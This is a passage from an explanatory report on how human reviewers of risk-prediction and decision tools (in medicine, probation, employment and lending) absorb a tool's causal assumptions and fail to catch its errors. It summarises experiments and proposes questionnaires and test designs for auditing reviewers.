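It would be natural to blame the tool and ask for a more accurate one. Nyberg and colleagues answer this with a small example in which the tool is perfectly calibrated, which means that among patients with any given prediction, the average outcome equals the prediction. In the example

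Y = X + effect × A + noise

and past doses do not depend on X. Doses can be negative here, which one can read as being below some standard level. In one version of the world the average past dose is 1 and each unit adds 1 to the outcome. In another version the average past dose is −1 and each unit subtracts 1. Treatment contributes 1 × 1 = 1 on average in one world and (−1) × (−1) = 1 in the other. The best prediction is X + 1 in both, and the records of X and Y look exactly alike. Yet raising the dose from 0 to 1 helps in one world and does equal harm in the other.

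In the world where treatment helps, a reviewer expects it to help and plans to give a dose of 1, but she is wrongly convinced that the average past dose was −1. For a patient with X = 1, the tool correctly predicts 2. She thinks the prediction should equal 1 minus the effect, so she concludes that the effect is −1. She switches to a dose of 0, and the patient's expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. If she had known the real average dose, the same prediction would have led her to the right choice.

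A hospital that only compares its tool's predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong in this case. That comparison measures how well the tool forecasts under the past treatment policy, but the reviewer is using the forecast to decide whether to depart from that policy.

### Flawless and flawed reasoning

Most worries about human review concern reviewers who reason badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one such failure, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of her own information although both rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor might read a scan, see a high score from a tool that used the same scan, and count the scan twice. In the model, AI assistance adds to what the person knows, but how she uses it distorts her judgment, and the distortion can outweigh the value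 of the added knowledge.

The reviewer in the 2-Step Agent combines her evidence correctly and does not make mistakes of this kind, but she can still do worse with the tool than without it. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that making the decision-maker more rational cannot fix this problem. Their result supports a 2025 warning by van Geloven and colleagues about using prediction models for treatment decisions.

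### How far the result carries

The simulations show that this kind of harm is possible. They contain no data on real people, so they can't show how often it happens. Experiments on people are needed to test whether reviewers revise their causal beliefs in anything like this way. The simulated world is very simple. All its relationships are linear, the treatment works equally well for everyone, and the reviewer sees a single prediction. She also knows the structure of the world and most of its numbers exactly, which no doctor does.

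The result depends on which beliefs the reviewer holds most firmly. The simulated reviewer is fairly sure about past dosing and much less sure about the treatment effect, so a surprising prediction mostly changes her view of the effect. A doctor with strong evidence from randomized trials that a treatment works would have good reason to conclude instead that she was wrong about the training data. The danger should therefore be greatest where good evidence about what works is scarce, as it is for many interventions in criminal justice.

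A second prediction might also correct her. The reviewer who believes in past doses of around 30 and an effect of 0.4 would expect the tool to predict 15 months for a patient with a weight of 100, but it would predict 16.5. Since she knows exactly how dose and survival depend on weight, she could work out from the two predictions that the effect is close to 1. Nyberg and colleagues leave repeated use of a tool to future work, so nobody has simulated how much a series of predictions would correct a reviewer. More predictions would not help in the calibration example, because past doses there did not depend on the patient's features, and any number of predictions would fit both worlds equally well.

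The simulated clinic also counts only one kind of harm, shorter survival. A higher dose always lengthens survival there, so the reviewer can cause harm only by giving too low a dose. If she underestimated past doses, she would overrate the treatment, and in a real clinic she might then give heavy chemotherapy to patients who gain little from it. The 5-month threshold presumably represents the burden of treatment, but the simulation does not subtract that burden from the patient's outcome, so it probably understates the ways a false belief about past treatment can hurt people.

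Nyberg and colleagues suggest an institution could use the framework to audit a tool before adopting it. The institution would ask future users what they believe about past treatment, the patient population, typical outcomes and the effect of treatment. It would then simulate each user's decisions with and without the tool, find the users whose patients would do worse, and identify the belief responsible so that training could address it. They add that the audit assumes roughly Bayesian users, so researchers would first have to check whether it works for real ones. A hospital could still learn from the answers alone. If half its oncologists think the tool was trained on untreated patients and the other half think it was trained on treated ones, at least half of them are wrong about the data.

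## How to measure whether reviewers have taken over the tool's theory

Once an assessor has written down a tool's causal claims, they need to ask reviewers both what each feature predicts and what would happen if someone changed it. Asking only how much a feature matters would not separate prediction from cause. A probation officer who answers that criminal friends matter a great deal may mean only that people with such friends get arrested again more often.

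The assessor also needs a comparison group, because a reviewer may have held the belief before she saw the tool. The most informative comparison has three groups. The first sees no tool, the second sees only its prediction, and the third sees the prediction with an explanation. If the second group answers differently from the first, the prediction itself has probably affected them. Any further difference in the third group comes from the explanation.

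### Office plants and salaries

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) used this design to study counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the tool's prediction. They recruited 93 people in the UK and Ireland through an online panel and asked them to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used several factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year, close to the British median. The remaining 32 also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor.

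The researchers made up nine factors to cover a range of cases. Education and working in the public or private sector could plausibly affect pay. An office plant and a smart watch seemed irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse were more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

For the office plant, the explanation group read that the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one. Everyone then gave three ratings from 0 to 100:

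- Expectation: would you expect employees who own an office plant to have a higher salary?
- Confidence: how confident are you in that answer?
- Action: would you recommend that Tom get an office plant in the hope of increasing his salary?

The explanation could accurately describe a real model, which might use the plant as a clue to salary much as the readmission model used the nausea drug. Someone who recommends the plant has probably mistaken a fact about the model for a fact about salaries.

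The explanation group gave higher Action ratings than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Expectation ratings were higher among people who saw the prediction than in the control group (p = 0.03), but the explanation did not raise them significantly further (p = 0.36). Participants seem to have taken the prediction as a sign that the factors go along with pay, and the explanation as a reason to change those factors.

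The effect did not appear for education and sector, where Action ratings did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.12). The control group already thought that a degree was a good way to earn more, so an explanation had little room to raise the rating. For the same reason, a questionnaire made up of claims that nearly every reviewer already accepts would not detect that reviewers had taken over the tool's theory.

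The effect was also small, with the group a person was in accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.03). Tešić and Hahn concluded that their experiment had too few participants to measure an effect of that size reliably. This matters most for the Expectation ratings, because finding no difference between two groups of about 30 people is weak evidence that none exists.

The Action question doesn't measure only causal belief either, because a plant is cheap and a participant might recommend one just in case. The researchers added "assuming Tom has the resources" to keep cost out of some answers, but participants could still recommend something because it is cheap. The explanations were also stronger than those most real tools would produce, since each of the nine factors could apparently have lifted Tom over the £30,000 line by itself.

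### A note about correlation

The second experiment had 271 participants and used the same materials. The researchers divided each of the three groups in two and gave a note to one half of each. For people who saw the AI system, the note explained that such systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it. The explanation group also read that the explanations described correlations.

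Among people without the note, the explanation again raised Action ratings above those for the prediction alone, but again did not significantly raise Expectation ratings (p = 0.31). This time, the prediction alone also raised Action ratings above those of the control group (p = 0.02), so a prediction without an explanation may also change causal beliefs. The first experiment found no sign of this, but the second experiment was about three times as large and so deserves more weight.

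The note lowered the explanation group's Action ratings (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It made no significant difference in the other groups. Since the prediction alone had raised ratings in this experiment, the note may have removed only the part of the effect that came from the explanation.

It is unclear how well such a note would work in an office. Participants read it on a separate page, saw a reminder before the questions, and finished the study in under nine minutes on average. The note also nearly gave them the right answer, so some may have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. A disclaimer in a manual is much easier to miss, as the COMPAS guide's statement about its need scales shows.

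Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much effect in areas that people know less well than salaries, because the explanations raised Action ratings most consistently for factors that participants thought had little to do with pay. They did not test this, and professional reviewers usually know their subject much better than the public does.

### Understanding a tool without believing it

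Asking reviewers whether an explanation helped them is an easy alternative, but their answers can mislead. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, of the form "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved", in four experiments with 731 participants in total. The decisions concerned a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, and an unfamiliar one, chemical safety.

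Participants in the first experiment found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but were no better at predicting the AI's decisions with them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions, and the counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than the causal ones did.

These experiments measured predictions and decisions, so they leave open whether anyone's beliefs about causes changed. They do show why a questionnaire should distinguish knowing what the tool predicts from believing it. A probation officer may know which answers produce a high LSI-R score and still think the instrument is nonsense. If the assessor asks her what the tool would predict for a man who drops his criminal friends, she can answer correctly without believing that his behaviour would change, so the assessor has to ask what she herself expects to happen.

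### What investors learned from explanations

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) report two studies of feature attributions that followed people from before they saw an explanation until after it was removed, within a single online session. Neither of the two studies above did this.

In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. Those who invested received 20 units if the borrower chose to repay and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

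Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made twenty more with an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had contributed to it. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without the system. Participants did not learn who had repaid during the study, so this information could not have caused any change in their approach.

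Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait affected the chance that a participant would invest. After the AI system was removed, people who had seen explanations gave 149% more weight to competitiveness and 59% more to patience than they had at the start. These two traits carried the most weight in the AI system's predictions, and participants already thought that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. People who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

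Participants at first relied most on agreeableness, a trait that hardly affected the system's predictions. They gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were on the screen, but went back to relying on it as before once the explanations disappeared. An assessor who had tested them only with the tool switched on would have wrongly concluded that they had changed their minds.

The explanations also made decisions worse. In the last stage, people who had seen them made the better-paying choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions, though the two groups had started out almost equal. The difference came mainly from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations still refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Those with explanations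 had seen a large negative bar for competitiveness and gave it more weight than the overall prediction, which already accounted for competitiveness.

People may adopt one part of a tool's theory without the rest. The system weighed competitiveness against nine other traits, but some participants seem to have learned mainly that competitive people do not repay.

### Property experts and a flat in Chemnitz

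The second study measured beliefs more directly. Researchers asked 153 professionals from the German property industry to estimate the asking price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after pricing eight flats, the professionals used sliders to state how many euros each of these features added or took away. While pricing them, some had no help, some saw an AI system's price prediction, and some saw both the prediction and how many euros each feature had contributed to it.

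Experts who had seen explanations changed their slider answers by an average of €299, compared with €166 for those with no help and €165 for those who had seen only a prediction. People do not give exactly the same answer twice, even when they have learned nothing in between, so without the two comparison groups an assessor would have attributed the whole €299 to the tool.

Bauer and colleagues described each new belief as a mixture of the old one and the explanation:

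new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Suppose an expert thinks that a balcony adds €200 and the explanation shows €600. If a is 0.75, her new belief is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 600 = €300. The balcony figures are invented, but the 0.25 weight on the explanation is realistic, because seeing explanations increased their influence on the experts' beliefs by about 25 percentage points.

The explanation influenced experts about 50% more strongly when it matched their existing belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For beliefs that experts held with high confidence, the estimated weight on the explanation was 0.45 when it matched their belief and 0.15 when it didn't. For beliefs they held less firmly, a match made no significant difference.

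The paper treats this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits an existing belief. That may be too harsh on the experts, because someone who has sold flats for twenty years has some reason to doubt the tool when its explanation shows balconies lowering the price. But even if such doubt is sensible, the pattern means that explanations tend to strengthen the views people already hold, including false ones.

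The experts then priced one more flat, without help, in Chemnitz. This is a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different property market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown that a high share of Green voters added about €652 and a low share took off about €613. The average estimates for Chemnitz, in euros per square metre, were:

| Share of Green voters in the district | No help earlier | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
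|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations apparently applied a pattern from two western cities to a place where they had no evidence for it. Their two averages differ by nearly €3,000, compared with about €500 for experts who had no help. But each average comes from a small number of people, and for the high share the effect of explanations was significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.1). The groups also did not differ significantly in how close they came to the actual prices.

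These sliders measured beliefs about how much a feature contributes to a price, which may not be causal beliefs. An expert can think that flats in Green-voting districts cost €650 more per square metre without believing that prices would rise if more residents voted Green. She probably treats the share of Green voters as a sign of what kind of district it is. The researchers could also have asked what would happen to prices if only the votes changed, to find out whether the experts had taken a forecasting rule from the tool or a theory about what makes flats expensive.

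### Job counsellors and their prior beliefs

Unlike volunteers in an online study, working reviewers handle real cases and answer to an employer. The closest evidence on them comes from a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess whether a newly unemployed person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, introduced a tool there that used 95 features to rate this risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and then stated their confidence from 1 to 5. Those in three job centres saw only the tool's assessment, while those in three others also saw the six features that had contributed most to it. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020.

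A feature attribution has the form "because X, therefore Y". It describes how the model reached its output, but a reader can easily take it as a description of the world. If the list of features shows that being over 56 contributed to a high rating, a counsellor may conclude that age keeps people out of work, which the attribution does not establish. Wan and colleagues theorised that when the list matches the counsellor's own ideas about the causes of unemployment, she takes it as evidence that she was right and becomes more confident than she should be.

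To test this, the researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final ratings rather than asking them. They used a regression to find the seven features that best explained those ratings, and treated these as the features the counsellors believed were strong causes. The features included age, a previous spell of long-term unemployment and a social integration subsidy.

Then they compared cases in which at least four of the six top features were on this list with cases in which none were. Showing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the matching cases than in the others, on the five-point scale. When the comparison cases could have up to two matching features, the difference shrank to 0.03 points. We would expect this if agreement between the list and the counsellor's beliefs raises confidence, though even the larger difference is modest.

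Counsellors gave their ratings after seeing the tool's, which weakens this evidence because the features that explain their ratings may partly be the tool's own. The paper acknowledges that, strictly, it models "algorithm + human" judgement. A second analysis reduces this problem by looking only at features that led counsellors to depart from the tool, and it found a similar pattern.

The other problem is that the researchers assigned whole job centres, not individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled the centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. Wan and colleagues reshuffled individual cases, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They reply that simple differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grows with the number of matching features. That is a fair point, but a study with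 more centres would have been more conclusive.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the same experiment that examines how the counsellors and the tool disagreed about college education. The tool tended to rate graduates as more likely to remain unemployed. Counsellors in the control group tended to lower those ratings, so the researchers inferred that these counsellors thought a degree protects people. By December 2021 the researchers knew who had stayed out of work and could check the ratings of all 156 counsellors against the outcomes.

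In the 5,728 cases where the tool predicted long-term unemployment, counsellors' final assessments became less accurate when college education appeared in the explanation, by about 10 percentage points beyond the general effect of seeing explanations. Most of the loss came from cases where counsellors changed the tool's prediction. In the control group, changing a high rating reduced accuracy by about 16 percentage points when a degree would have appeared in the explanation, and by about 43 points in other cases. The counsellors' belief about graduates may therefore have contained some useful knowledge. When they could see that the tool disagreed with this belief, the loss in the graduate cases rose from 16 to about 28 points.

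Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict drew attention to the degree and away from other facts about the person. That is plausible, but they did not measure attention. Accuracy is also hard to judge because counsellors help people find work. If a high rating led to more help, and the help succeeded, a correct rating would count as a mistake. The pandemic also began partway through the experiment, although it affected both groups.

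The main weakness for measuring uptake is that the researchers inferred beliefs from overrides. A counsellor might lower a graduate's rating because she thinks degrees help people find work, because she has noticed that graduates leave the register sooner, or because she does not want to label a young person as a bad prospect. The records look the same in each case. They also do not show whether counsellors who kept seeing "college education" on the list came to agree with the tool.

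None of the studies described here asked working reviewers about causes before a tool arrived and again after months of use. None tested explanations written by a language model, which could join several features into a fluent story about why a person is at risk. Such a story might suggest causes more strongly than a bar chart does, or it might include better warnings. Evidence on other alternatives is thin too. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) points out that most research has concerned feature-based explanations. The wider literature has a similar gap. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, a review of 107 experimental user studies was undertaken because it was unclear how explanations, users' perceptions and real-world outcomes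 are connected.

### A belief questionnaire

An agency can fill part of this gap for its own reviewers with a short questionnaire. The example below concerns the LSI-R and the disputed claim that people would offend less if they gave up their criminal friends.

| Purpose | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Predictive belief | Of 100 probationers with criminal friends, how many would you expect the police to rearrest within two years? Of 100 without such friends? |
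| Causal belief | Suppose the 100 with criminal friends gave them up, and nothing else about their lives changed. How many would you expect the police to rearrest? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer about giving up these friends, from 0 to 100? |
| Past treatment | What had courts and probation services done with most of the people in the tool's training data? |
| Reasons | What makes you think so? |

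Suppose an officer expects 50 rearrests among people with criminal friends and 30 among people without them. She expects that the first group would have 40 if those friends were gone. Her predictive gap is 50 − 30 = 20 and her causal effect is 50 − 40 = 10, so she thinks removing the friends would close half the gap. An officer who regards criminal friends only as a warning sign would still expect 50 rearrests without them, which gives a causal effect of zero.

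The assessor should repeat these questions for perhaps six or eight features. Most should come from the written list of the tool's causal claims, preferably ones on which reviewers disagree. At least one should be like the office plant, a feature that could help a forecast but hardly anyone would think of changing. Others should be plausible causes that the tool leaves out, such as heavy policing, because an officer who has taken over the LSI-R's theory might come to think policing matters less. Questions about the tool's own items would not reveal this.

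Reviewers should answer without seeing the tool, on a form that does not mention it. Otherwise some will report what the tool would predict, and others will copy an explanation they would forget the next day, as the investors did with agreeableness.

It is best to question reviewers first before the tool arrives. The agency then randomly assigns them to work without the tool, with its prediction alone, or with the prediction and the usual report, and asks everyone the same questions again after several months. The agency needs the prediction-only group if it wants to know whether changing the report would help, but can leave it out if it only wants to know whether reviewers have taken over the tool's theory. Where colleagues share and discuss cases, assigning whole offices makes more sense, but six offices would be too few for a firm conclusion.

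Getting enough reviewers is likely to be difficult. By a standard calculation, detecting an effect as small as the one in the first salary experiment would take about 300 people across the three groups, if each gave a single rating. Asking every reviewer about several claims, both before and after, should reduce that number because it accounts for existing differences between people. A small agency could pool its results with those of other agencies. If it can't, it should treat its results as a rough indication, and not take the lack of a significant difference as proof that its reviewers are unaffected.

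Uptake means that reviewers' causal answers move towards the tool's theory more than the answers of reviewers who never saw the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers with the tool first expect 8 fewer rearrests per 100 if offenders no longer had criminal friends, and later expect 15 fewer. Officers without the tool go from 8 to 10. The estimate of uptake is (15 − 8) − (10 − 8) = 5 rearrests per 100. The assessor should decide in advance how large a change would matter, and check that answers about unrelated features did not move just as much. If only the predictive answers change, the officers have learned something about who gets rearrested but have not adopted the tool's theory of why.

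The assessor should report results separately for reviewers who agreed with the claim at the start and those who did not, because an average can hide a growing division between them. If officers who already blamed criminal friends become more certain while the sceptics don't change their minds, the average moves only a little even though the office is more divided. The property experts' answers suggest that this is a real possibility.

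Many agencies will have used their tool for years and have no answers from before it was introduced. They can question new recruits before training and again later, or compare their staff with those of a similar agency that has no tool. Both comparisons are weaker, because recruits also learn from colleagues and agencies differ in other ways. The reasons reviewers give in their own words can help. An officer who cites a man she supervised has at least some basis for her belief outside the tool, while one who can cite only the score report probably does not.

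If the answers show that reviewers have adopted a claim from the tool, the assessor should compare the claim with the best evidence from trials or other causal research. If it is false or unproven, the assessor should then find out whether reviewers who believe it can still catch the errors it would hide.

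## How to test whether reviewers can judge without the tool and against it

Reviewers who have adopted a false claim from the tool may still catch the errors that claim would otherwise hide, because the case file contains other evidence. The assessor therefore has to test directly how well reviewers catch wrong advice. An agency can usually learn from its records how often reviewers agree with the tool, but that figure is very little help in judging how well they catch its errors.

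### Agreement and the catch rate

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Reviewers override it 60 times, and the advice is wrong in 20 of those cases.

| | Advice wrong | Advice sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Reviewer agrees | 80 | 860 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Reviewers agree with the tool 940 / 1,000 = 94% of the time. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong advice that they override, is 20 / 100 = 20%. They also override 40 / 900 = 4.4% of the correct advice. In a yes-or-no decision, each of those 40 overrides turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the reviewers end up with 80 + 40 = 120 errors, compared with 100 if they had always followed the tool.

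Agreement would still be 94% if all 60 overrides had corrected wrong advice, leaving 40 errors, or if all 60 had rejected correct advice, leaving 160. Overrides reduce errors only when more than half are right, and here only a third are. This count treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that would accept several needless admissions to prevent one death should weight the two kinds of error differently.

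Reviewers can often disagree with a tool and still be influenced by it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. They were randomly assigned to work alone, with a tool that ignored gender and nationality, or with a tool that used both and strongly favoured men. Even when the tool graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Yet those who worked alone tended to favour women, and those with the discriminatory tool tended to favour men. They followed it as often as others followed the fair tool, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead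 them to discriminate. Its influence on each choice was weak, but it reversed the overall pattern because it was always in the same direction.

A 20% catch rate might only mean that the errors were hard to see, so testers need a baseline. Suppose matched reviewers judged the same 1,000 cases before seeing the advice, and disagreed with it in 55 of the 100 cases where it was wrong. In that case, seeing the advice reduced the number of errors caught by 35, from 55 to 20.

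If the matched reviewers also disagreed with the tool in 200 of the 900 sound cases, they would have made 45 + 200 = 245 errors on their own, about twice as many as the reviewers who saw the advice. A tool can therefore reduce the total number of errors and still make its reviewers much worse at catching its mistakes. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch those mistakes needs to know both the total number of errors and how many of the tool's mistakes reviewers miss.

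The assessor also has to know which advice is wrong, and this is difficult with predictions. If a man with a 10% risk of rearrest is rearrested, the score may still have been right. If the court detains him instead, nobody finds out what he would have done. It is safer to use closed cases with errors the assessor can verify, such as a score calculated from another person's record, or cases where experts working without the tool agree that its advice is unsound.

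### Four test designs

| Design | What reviewers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | Record a decision, see the advice, then decide again | Which right answers they abandon, and which wrong ones they correct |
| Planted errors | Review cases where the assessor has made some of the advice wrong | The catch rate for each type of error |
| Random provision | Work with the tool or without it, as chance decides | The tool's overall effect on decisions |
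| Unaided cases after use | Judge new cases with the tool switched off, alongside people who never had it | Whether the tool's patterns persist, and whether skill has declined |

If reviewers record a judgement before seeing the tool's advice, an assessor can track each change of mind. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) call it a positive consultation when someone drops a wrong answer for correct advice, and a negative consultation when someone drops a right answer for incorrect advice. They counted both in an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices. Feature-based explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was associated with fewer negative consultations. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, and both were associated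 with more negative consultations. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust, so something else may explain the link between trust and errors. An assessor who looked only at the final answers would miss these opposing patterns.

The weakness of this design is that committing to an answer may make people more careful. They may then do better in the test than reviewers do in ordinary work, where they see the score as soon as they open the file.

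Planted errors should include some that reviewers would miss if they believed the tool's causal theory. For the pneumonia models, the assessor could mix clerical errors, such as a wrong age, with cases where the tool recommends sending home an asthmatic patient who needs intensive care. Suppose that doctors who have used the tool for years catch 70% of the clerical errors and 20% of the asthma errors, while doctors who have never used it catch 70% and 60%. The experienced users are evidently still reading the files, but they have learned something that stops them from recognising the asthma errors.

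Overriding the tool should also take as much effort in the test as it does in the real job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. If an override normally requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a test that requires only a click will overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Planted errors must not affect real people, so they should go in closed cases, or in live ones that somebody corrects before the decision takes effect.

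A test with few errors to catch gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 2 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. An agency can usually estimate the rate for a whole office, but it should not rank reviewers by their individual results.

Providing the tool at random measures its total effect, which combines the effect of useful information with that of any loss of attention or change in belief. Green and Chen's 2019 pretrial experiment used this design, so comparing decisions alone could not show why the risk score had failed to improve those decisions. The way researchers hand out the tool can also alter how reviewers use it.

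### How a trial can change its reviewers

Many trials decide case by case whether the reviewer sees the tool's output. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, only in even-numbered cases. To compare the two sets of cases, researchers have to assume that a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this assumption. A judge who gets a score only half the time may ignore it in order to treat all defendants consistently. Or she may notice patterns in the scores and apply them to cases without scores.

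Raji and Liu define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she follows the tool when she would otherwise have decided differently. Earlier work, including Green and Chen's, treated this as a fixed trait of the person. In one of Raji and Liu's models, it rises with exposure:

responsiveness = b + a × share of earlier cases in which she saw a score

Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, and that always following the tool would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. A judge who sees scores in half her cases has a responsiveness of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the measured effect in the trial is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, her responsiveness rises to 0.7 and the effect rises to 14 points, so the trial would have understated the effect of the policy the court was considering.

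Responsiveness can also fall during a trial. In a second model, a judge has a limited capacity to act on warnings and follows fewer of them as the tool labels more people high-risk. A trial that shows the score in only half the cases then overstates the effect of showing it in every case. In a third model, the judge learns the outcomes, sees the tool make mistakes and stops trusting it. Similarly, a test with many planted errors and feedback after each case could teach reviewers to distrust the tool. Their catch rate would rise during the test and might fall again at work. It is therefore better to plant few errors and withhold the answers until the end.

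Raji and Liu tested their models on data from the Wisconsin trial, with several simulated judges in place of the real one. Giving one simulated judge every score and another none, instead of giving each half, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu assumed how the judges would respond, so these results show how badly a trial could mislead but are not evidence that the Wisconsin trial did. The trial's own researchers had checked whether one case affected another by reshuffling the order of the cases, and found nothing significant. Raji and Liu argue that this test could not have detected the problem, because reshuffling leaves the judge's average exposure unchanged.

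Their remedy is to randomize reviewers as well as cases, so that some reviewers always see the tool, some never do and some see it part of the time. This takes many more reviewers than a trial with one judge, so a small agency may have to join with other agencies.

### Errors that continued after the tool was gone

Carry-over occurs when people learn a pattern from a tool and keep applying it in judgements they make without the tool. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half had the opposite rule. Everyone practised their rule before starting.

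A simulated AI then labelled the samples for some participants. It labelled every kind of sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always labelled positive. Participants could see the sample next to the label, and those who worked without the AI rarely misjudged the 40% dark samples. In the second experiment, 199 people judged 60 samples with or without the AI, and then 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, in either order. The table gives their error rates on the samples the AI mislabelled.

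| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. In the third experiment, their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. People who first practiced without the AI did the task almost perfectly, but once it started advising them, they made just as many errors as those who had started with it.

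These figures also show why an agency needs a comparison group that has never used the tool. If it only switched the tool off for an afternoon and compared its reviewers' judgements with and without it, it could greatly underestimate the tool's effect. In the third experiment, that method would put the AI's effect at 37% − 33% = 4 percentage points. Compared with people who had not yet seen the AI, the effect was 37% − 7% = 30 points. The unaided judgements were almost as bad as the aided ones because the AI had already influenced the people making them.

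Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second fits better, because inattentive people should also have misjudged samples with 60% dark cells, which were just as close to the dividing line, but participants got only 1% or 2% of those wrong in the unaided phase. That phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI called an average of 2.9 of these five positive, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

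The paper says that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but the experiments cannot support this because the unaided phase followed in the same session. They do not show whether the error would last a few days or persist after a conversation with a colleague. The participants were also students and online volunteers with no experience of the task.

Later work partly fills that last gap. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Vicente and colleagues gave 86 medical students a similar task, with an unassisted control group. After the AI was removed, the students again reproduced its systematic error and extended it to other cases. The AI also affected their accuracy on the kinds of case it had gotten right. The paper treats these two effects as opposite, so a single score for "dependence on the tool" would hide the difference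 between them.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, replicated the effect in 243 online participants, one group of whom never had the AI. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the error rates were:

| Group | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that such systems make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
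| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors afterwards than those who never had it. The warned group did not differ significantly from either the control group or the unwarned group, so this experiment leaves the warning's benefit uncertain, although Vicente and Matute conclude from the comparison with the control group that it reduced carry-over. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 people, gives better support for the warning, since those who received it made fewer errors overall.

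More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the 243-person experiment said they had noticed it making mistakes. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed it in many of the cases where it was wrong. A reviewer who tells an assessor that "of course the tool makes mistakes" may likewise be unable to identify which of today's scores are wrong.

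All of these tissue experiments come from the same group of researchers, and replication by others would make the result more secure.

### First judgements that drift

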